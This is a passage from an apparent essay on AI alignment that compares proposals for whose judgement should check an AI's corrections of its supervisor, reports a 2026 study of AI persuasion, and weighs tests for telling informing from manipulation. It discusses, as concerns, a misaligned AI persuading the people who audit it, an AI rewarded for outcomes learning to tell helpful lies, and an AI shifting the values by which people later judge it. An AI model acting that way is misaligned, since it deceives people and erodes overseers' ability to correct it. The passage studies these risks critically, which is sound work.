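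This is a good case for automating part of the research, but it does not remove the danger of discovering a mistake only after deployment. The paper's argument also depends on the developer being overconfident. She could allow for unidentified assumptions by raising her estimate of the risk, but then she might never be confident enough to deploy anything.

### Who can check the correction?

Researchers have proposed several answers to the question of whose standard should prevail. A practical way to compare them is to ask who, under each answer, could tell whether an AI's correction of a supervisor was right.

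#### Keep the human decision final

Under this rule, the supervisor checks the correction and may reject it. Nobody has to prove first that the AI knows better, which is an advantage while its reports are hard to verify. As in the off-switch example, deferring can be the better choice even when the supervisor is often wrong. But a final decision settles only what the AI will do. If the supervisor cannot follow the evidence about knees, we learn no more about the operation from her refusal than we did from her approval.

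Which people decide also matters. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) distinguishes the developers, companies and users for whom an AI acts from the people it affects. For example, software that directs police patrols based on past arrests most affects the communities with the least power to correct it. LaCroix therefore treats alignment as a matter of governance, in which institutions decide whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs. On this view, a human veto is not enough unless the people affected can also contest how others use that veto.

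#### Aim at what people would conclude on reflection

The most ambitious version of considered judgement is coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. It would have an AI pursue what humanity would collectively want if people were more rational, better informed and more united. This would let the AI correct people's mistakes in the name of their own aims.

Nobody can observe that verdict, but people can test small parts of it. If an AI predicts that 80% of raters would change their minds about the knee after reading the trial, a developer can show the trial to a sample of raters. If only 30% change their minds, the AI has misjudged how they reflect. No such test exists for what a wiser and more united humanity would want. Kazeev and Phan add that an idealised humanity might approve of deceiving people for their own good, in which case an AI that followed that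 humanity's wishes would deceive them.

#### Follow the norms of a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects the assumptions that preferences adequately represent human values and that being rational means satisfying preferences as fully as possible. It proposes that an AI should follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on those standards. For a medical chatbot, the standards might include describing the evidence fairly and saying when the evidence departs from official guidelines.

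An auditor can compare the chatbot's conduct with written standards, which is easier than working out what a rater would have wanted. But she still has to find out whether the chatbot described the evidence correctly, and negotiation can't settle that. It is also unclear who should negotiate. Großmann accepts that a fair process is more plausible than a single correct set of values, but objects that people must then agree on what makes a process fair. Kazeev and Phan worry that negotiators who accept bribery could end up endorsing it.

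How a developer enforces the standards may also determine whether people can challenge them. Smart and colleagues warn that replacing human raters with AI judges could leave people with fewer ways to contest a model's values.

#### Aim at aspirations

Kazeev and Phan want developers to build AI around what people aspire to, because most people say they want accuracy and honesty from AI but give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. The AI's objective would be competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, but it would have to stay accurate, honest and lawful. Within these limits, it could adapt to local customs and to reasonable differences in values, such as how much weight to give family or career.

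This position gives the clearest answer to who can check. Anyone with the data can compare medical advice with clinical results. Kazeev and Phan would check honesty by asking a model the same question in different ways and seeing whether its stated confidence matches its internal probabilities. But clinical results can take years, and many questions have none. The honesty test depends on reading the model's beliefs correctly. That is the difficulty in the diamond example, because a human simulator could also give consistent answers.

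Critics may object that these limits express one culture's values. Kazeev and Phan accept that their proposal comes from a particular tradition, but reply that each limit can be tested independently of anyone's preferences. This reply is strong for factual accuracy, which depends on how the world is, but weaker for the decision to put accuracy ahead of everything that might compete with it, because no measurement can justify that priority. Kazeev and Phan also compromise on how strict the limits should be. They would let an AI write a persuasive sales pitch, because users would abandon an assistant that refused, but would not let it invent a customer's testimonial.

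#### Let people and AI shape values together

Zeng and colleagues expect that very advanced AI would not simply keep conventional human values, and they think people should change too. The principles they suggest for humans include empathy and respect for an AI's privacy. Their proposal applies only to future systems with at least general human-level intelligence, because they consider today's AI incapable of taking part. They want fixed red lines, such as protecting human safety, and they admit that nothing guarantees harmony between people and such systems.

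There is good reason to let an AI's values develop, because an AI tied forever to the values of one period would preserve that period's mistakes. Großmann notes, for example, that many views on gender and sexuality that were common a few decades ago may no longer be acceptable. But changes in values are the hardest corrections to check. Großmann calls it "performative target shift" when an AI changes the values by which people later judge it. Suppose years of conversation with AI make people more willing to let it choose their medical treatment. They will then approve of an AI that does so, but their approval cannot show that the change was an improvement. Comparing them with people who rarely use AI might show that AI caused the change, but not whether it was for the better.

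Zeng and colleagues mention research on algorithms that learn from the history of human moral progress, but they propose no test for distinguishing progress from successful persuasion. Until such a test exists, people need to be able to reverse any change in values that they made under an AI's influence, which they can do only if they are still willing to.

### When the AI can change the judge's mind

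People's values can shift over years, but an AI can also influence them in a single conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in the UK to rate how far they agreed with a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person then exchanged text messages with an AI or a human trying to persuade them, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. The debaters included four world champions, who had researched the topics and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000.

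| Who did the persuading | Extra agreement compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI | 13.9 points |

In a separate experiment with real money, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 15p more than those who had talked to professional canvassers.

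The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers restricted it to human length and speed, it was only as persuasive as the debaters who had practised against it, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, persuasiveness was more closely related to the total number of claims than to the number of accurate ones. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had "lied or made things up".

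Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI could use persuasion on the people who audit it, but they did not test this. Their participants were online volunteers giving opinions on policy, and the AI had instructions to persuade them. A trained auditor who can consult records might resist better. The effects also faded, from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. But this fading does little to protect supervision, because an approval can take effect the same day and a rater's click becomes training data even if she later changes her mind.

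One possible safeguard is to limit how much an AI may say in its own defence, and how fast. The experiment suggests that this would reduce the AI's persuasiveness only to about the level of skilled people. A short limit could also exclude evidence that the supervisor needs. Having someone else check the AI's claims before the supervisor reads them would address the accuracy problem more directly, but would take longer.

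#### Informing or manipulating?

A supervisor can learn from an AI that knows more than she does only if it can change her mind. But accuracy alone does not make that influence legitimate. If the chatbot cited thirty genuine studies in favour of exercise and left out the three best studies against it, every statement would be true, but the doctor would still be misled.

A better test is whether the same approach would work as well for a false conclusion. Researchers could have an AI argue for some conclusions they know are right and some they know are wrong. If its arguments moved supervisors 14 points towards the conclusion in both cases, they would be persuasive but wouldn't help supervisors judge, whereas a shift of 14 points towards right conclusions and 2 points towards wrong ones would show that they did help. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, accurate and inaccurate claims were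 about equally persuasive, so persuading people through volume of argument does badly on this test.

The test is not enough, because a lie can also lead someone to a true conclusion. A patient might exercise more faithfully if the chatbot said that exercise was certain to cure him. Kazeev and Phan point out that an AI rewarded only for good outcomes would learn to tell such lies. They would forbid these lies even when they did good, and allow the AI only what an honest doctor may do, such as choosing what to emphasise and when to say it. The boundary is not sharp, since they also count strategic omissions as dishonest. It may help to ask whether the influence would still work if it were explained. A doctor can tell her patient that she began with the encouraging results because he seemed frightened, and they will still encourage him, but if she tells him that she exaggerated the chance of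 a cure, she cannot expect him to go on believing it.

Neither test works well when the dispute is about values. If the chatbot persuades the patient to worry less about complications, there is no correct amount of worry to compare his with. The chatbot can still tell him how common complications are, describe what living with one is like, and set out reasons people have given for and against the operation. It should ask how much he minds the risk before giving its own view, and record his answer so that he or somebody else can later see whether the conversation changed how he felt.
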